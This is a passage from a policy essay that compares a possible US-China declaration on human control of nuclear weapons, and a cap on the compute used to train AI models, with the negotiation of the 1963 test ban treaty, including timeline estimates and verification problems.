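American legislation moves slowly even when it concerns only the government's own forces. In June Senator Mark Kelly introduced a bill to preserve human accountability for military AI, and Congress had not passed it by late November, according to Frudd. The new Congress may be more willing to regulate. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence. But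 the Democrats may also press for stricter chip controls, which would make Beijing less inclined to bargain.

### A written declaration on nuclear weapons

If Trump and Xi wanted to sign a joint declaration that only a person may decide to use nuclear weapons, they could agree to it at Miami without sending anyone abroad to find out whether the other was interested. Their officials could start with the Lima sentence.

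If they signed that sentence unchanged, they would need little more than a translation check and a review by their commanders. The author estimates that this would take one to three months. The lower figure comes from the tactical weapons withdrawals of 1991, which Bush and Gorbachev announced within 30 days of Bush's request for proposals. The upper figure comes from the eleven weeks delegates needed for the hotline memorandum.

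A more useful declaration would define the decision, for example by requiring a named official to approve both the launch and the targets, and by forbidding any arrangement in which weapons fire if nobody intervenes. Both militaries would then have to examine their existing procedures, and neither would want to reveal them. The author estimates that this version would take four months to a year. The September arrangements, which contained no definitions, took 19 weeks from Trump's first mention of guardrails, and the Lima sentence came a year after Woodside.

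China might also ask for something in return. It has a declared policy of not using nuclear weapons first, which the United States has never adopted. If Xi tied the declaration to an American promise on first use, Trump would face roughly the problem that Gromyko created for Harriman with the non-aggression pact. Trump could offer to discuss the promise later, as Harriman did with the pact. Direct contact between the two presidents would help most with such a dispute, because only they could settle it quickly.

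Neither side could verify the declaration, and private companies would have little role in it. Leaders could therefore control almost the whole timetable, but the declaration would constrain them very little.

### A limit on training the most capable models

A training limit would have to start with a quantity that inspectors could measure, such as the number of calculations used to train a model. If a data centre runs *N* chips, each capable of *r* calculations a second, and uses a fraction *u* of that capacity for *t* seconds, the total is *N* × *r* × *u* × *t*. With invented figures of 100,000 chips, 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second, 40 percent use and 90 days, this comes to about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup>. If a treaty set the limit at 10<sup>26</sup>, that run would use about three times the allowed amount.

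The inspectors could estimate *N* from the size of the building and its power supply. They would have more trouble telling what the chips had been doing, because companies use the same chips to train new models and to answer customers' questions. This resembles the old problem of telling a bomb from an earthquake. A company could also split a training run across four sites with 25,000 chips each. Each site would perform about 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, so an inspector watching only one of them would see a run within the limit.

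To catch this, inspectors would need records from inside many data centres, and probably equipment on the chips themselves. American companies would fear for their trade secrets, since they already accuse Chinese developers of exploiting their models. A Chinese company with smuggled American chips would have to show them to inspectors. The two governments would also need a way to lower the limit over time, because better methods let developers build more capable models with the same number of calculations.

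The negotiators of 1963 got around their dispute over inspections by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. An equivalent for AI is hard to find. Foreigners can observe buildings and electricity use most easily, but limiting those would hold back ordinary commercial services along with dangerous models, and would not stop a company from training a dangerous model in a permitted building.

Trump would also have to give up a condition. He told reporters in September that China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was far ahead. In 1958, by contrast, Hans Bethe argued that a halt would preserve an American lead. The researcher Kyle Chan makes a partly similar point in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, saying that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve discussions. Trump might accept a limit if he came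 to see it as a way to keep the lead, but Xi would then have reason to refuse.

The following table puts both proposals through the steps of 1963. The durations for AI are the author's own estimates.

| Step | 1963 | Nuclear declaration | Training limit | What leaders can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree to negotiate | 54 days from the April letter | Days or weeks | Two to four months | Shorten it |
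| Write a text | Western draft ready since 1962 | Days for the Lima sentence; months with definitions | Years, alongside the technical work | Set deadlines |
| Drop a blocking condition | 78 days from the April letter | Perhaps not needed | No basis for an estimate | Decide it themselves |
| Develop ways to check compliance | Largely complete for atmospheric tests | None available | Three to six years | Provide money and access |
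| Bind private companies | Not needed | Not needed | Up to two years, alongside the technical work | Propose laws and press for them |
| Finish and approve | 87 days from the first Moscow meeting to entry into force | Days | Three to eight months | Shorten the bargaining |

The estimate of two to four months for agreeing to negotiate the training limit comes from two cases. Khrushchev took 54 days to accept the Western envoys. Trump and Xi agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to start talks on AI. Officials expected to hold the talks in September, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), and the first session took place 128 days after the summit.

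The technical estimate is based on the Geneva test ban conference, which lasted 39 months, and the negotiations on intermediate-range missiles, which lasted about six years. Anthropic gives a longer timescale, saying that such verification regimes took decades. The estimate for legislation is two years because each Congress lasts that long and unpassed bills lapse when it ends. The upper figure for the last step allows two months for bargaining and six months from signature to entry into force, which is how long the missile treaty took.

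The steps that must follow one another would take about three and a half to seven years in total, not counting any time for a leader to drop a condition. If Trump and Xi opened the talks within weeks and sent envoys with the authority to finish them, they might save less than half a year. They could save more by giving engineers from both countries early access to data centres, but they cannot know in advance whether the engineers would succeed.

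The trade talks show how far officials can lag behind their leaders even on simple matters. In September Trump and Xi endorsed tariff cuts on US$30 billion of goods in each direction. Most of the items were uncontroversial, but the deal was still unfinished the week before the two leaders met in Shenzhen. Guo asked CNA how the two governments could discuss anything larger if they could not manage this.

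### Who wants leaders to negotiate

Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison made an early case for leader-level talks in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2023. They wanted Biden and Xi to discuss the dangers of AI privately and appoint a group of American and Chinese scientists to advise them. They thought governments could not take as long over AI as they had over nuclear arms control. The presidents met at Woodside a month later and agreed to a dialogue between officials.

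In July 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and other scientists from China and the West met in Shanghai and called for international red lines on AI that governments could verify. Like Kissinger and Allison, they assumed that the United States and China could cooperate on safety while competing in most other ways.

By 2026 the supporters had a range of quite different motives. Former American officials quoted by Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, argued that talks would teach Washington about Chinese advances and vulnerabilities. This modest case for dialogue holds even if the two sides never agree on anything. In Shanghai, a commentary from Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising and credited the May summit with bringing AI into a more pragmatic dialogue.

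More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July asking the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, cites the letter and recommends using the dialogue with China to write joint guidelines and prepare verification measures. That would start the slowest part of the work while the presidents still disagree about whether a limit is desirable.

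In June Amodei called the world's policy apparatus "slow and rickety" and judged its early actions at least a year behind the technology. Yet The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* notes that he framed cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies that would use export controls against autocracies. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* replies that a catastrophic loss of control would harm both members and outsiders, and that verification requires access to the places where the risks are. If some of the most capable models are Chinese, an agreement that excludes China cannot provide that access.

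### Objections and replies

Seth Center, who helped lead the American side at Geneva in 2024, doubts that the Chinese government wants what these advocates want. He recalls in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that the Chinese delegation was courteous but sought geopolitical advantage. He thinks Beijing may treat American companies' warnings as a chance to sell its own models abroad while Americans argue among themselves.

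Center says that more Chinese researchers now take the risks of AI seriously, that Chinese leaders discuss them more openly, and that having several capable models has given China confidence. He still thinks a "mega treaty" is unlikely, but believes the two governments might cooperate on narrow security risks if Washington can test and verify what China promises. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, quoted by ABC News, also sees a shared interest in avoiding catastrophe, but thinks competition makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

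Other critics focus on definitions. The investor Stephen Wu asks in The Straits Times whether an "incident" under the September agreement would mean a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would answer the call. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that governments should work out these details before paying "a terrible price".

Supporters can answer that vague language also helped in 1963. Harriman and Gromyko never specified which "extraordinary events" would justify leaving the treaty, and they might have argued for weeks if they had tried. But they could leave that phrase undefined because everyone knew what a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere was. In a declaration on human control, the main obligation itself would be undefined. A short list of examples might be enough to start the incident channel. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, also quoted in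 The Straits Times, offers one: AI agents from one country break into sensitive infrastructure in the other, and the first country's government needs to show that it did not order an attack.

The objection about verification is harder to answer. The best reply is that a promise can hold without inspectors if both sides would want to keep it anyway, as Bush and Gorbachev showed with many of their tactical weapons. This may work for nuclear decisions, since few leaders would want a machine to start a nuclear war. It works badly for a training limit, because a company or government that cheated might gain the lead that both countries are competing for. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng that easier agreements can build mutual trust, though he was discussing farm goods. Such trust might persuade the two sides to admit engineers to a few data centres, but the engineers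 would still need a way to determine what the chips were doing.

### After the leaders leave

Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things". Critics can take this as a warning that the two men's understandings will lapse when either leaves office, as the follow-up to Lima did when Biden left.

The test ban is the best counterexample. Macmillan resigned in October 1963, the month the treaty entered into force. Kennedy was assassinated six weeks after it took effect, and Khrushchev's colleagues removed him on 14 October 1964. Two days later China exploded its first nuclear bomb in the atmosphere. Harriman had demanded a right to withdraw from the treaty in just that event, but neither Lyndon Johnson nor the new Soviet leaders used it.

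Both countries had several reasons to stay in the treaty. The Senate had approved it, so Johnson inherited a legal obligation with supporters in both parties. The Joint Chiefs had obtained their safeguards, and both countries could keep developing weapons underground. Each could see that the other was complying. The treaty required no further meetings or inspections, so it did not depend on whether the next leaders got along.

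A declaration on nuclear use would share only the last of these advantages. It could survive a change of president because nobody had a reason to repudiate it. It may also help that Xi is still in office, since he endorsed human control with Biden and raised it again with Trump. A training limit would need continuous cooperation between inspectors and companies, so a new president or a bad year in US-China relations could more easily disrupt it. Another American president would also have to complete it, because Trump's term ends in January 2029 and even the shortest estimate above puts a finished treaty in the middle of 2030.
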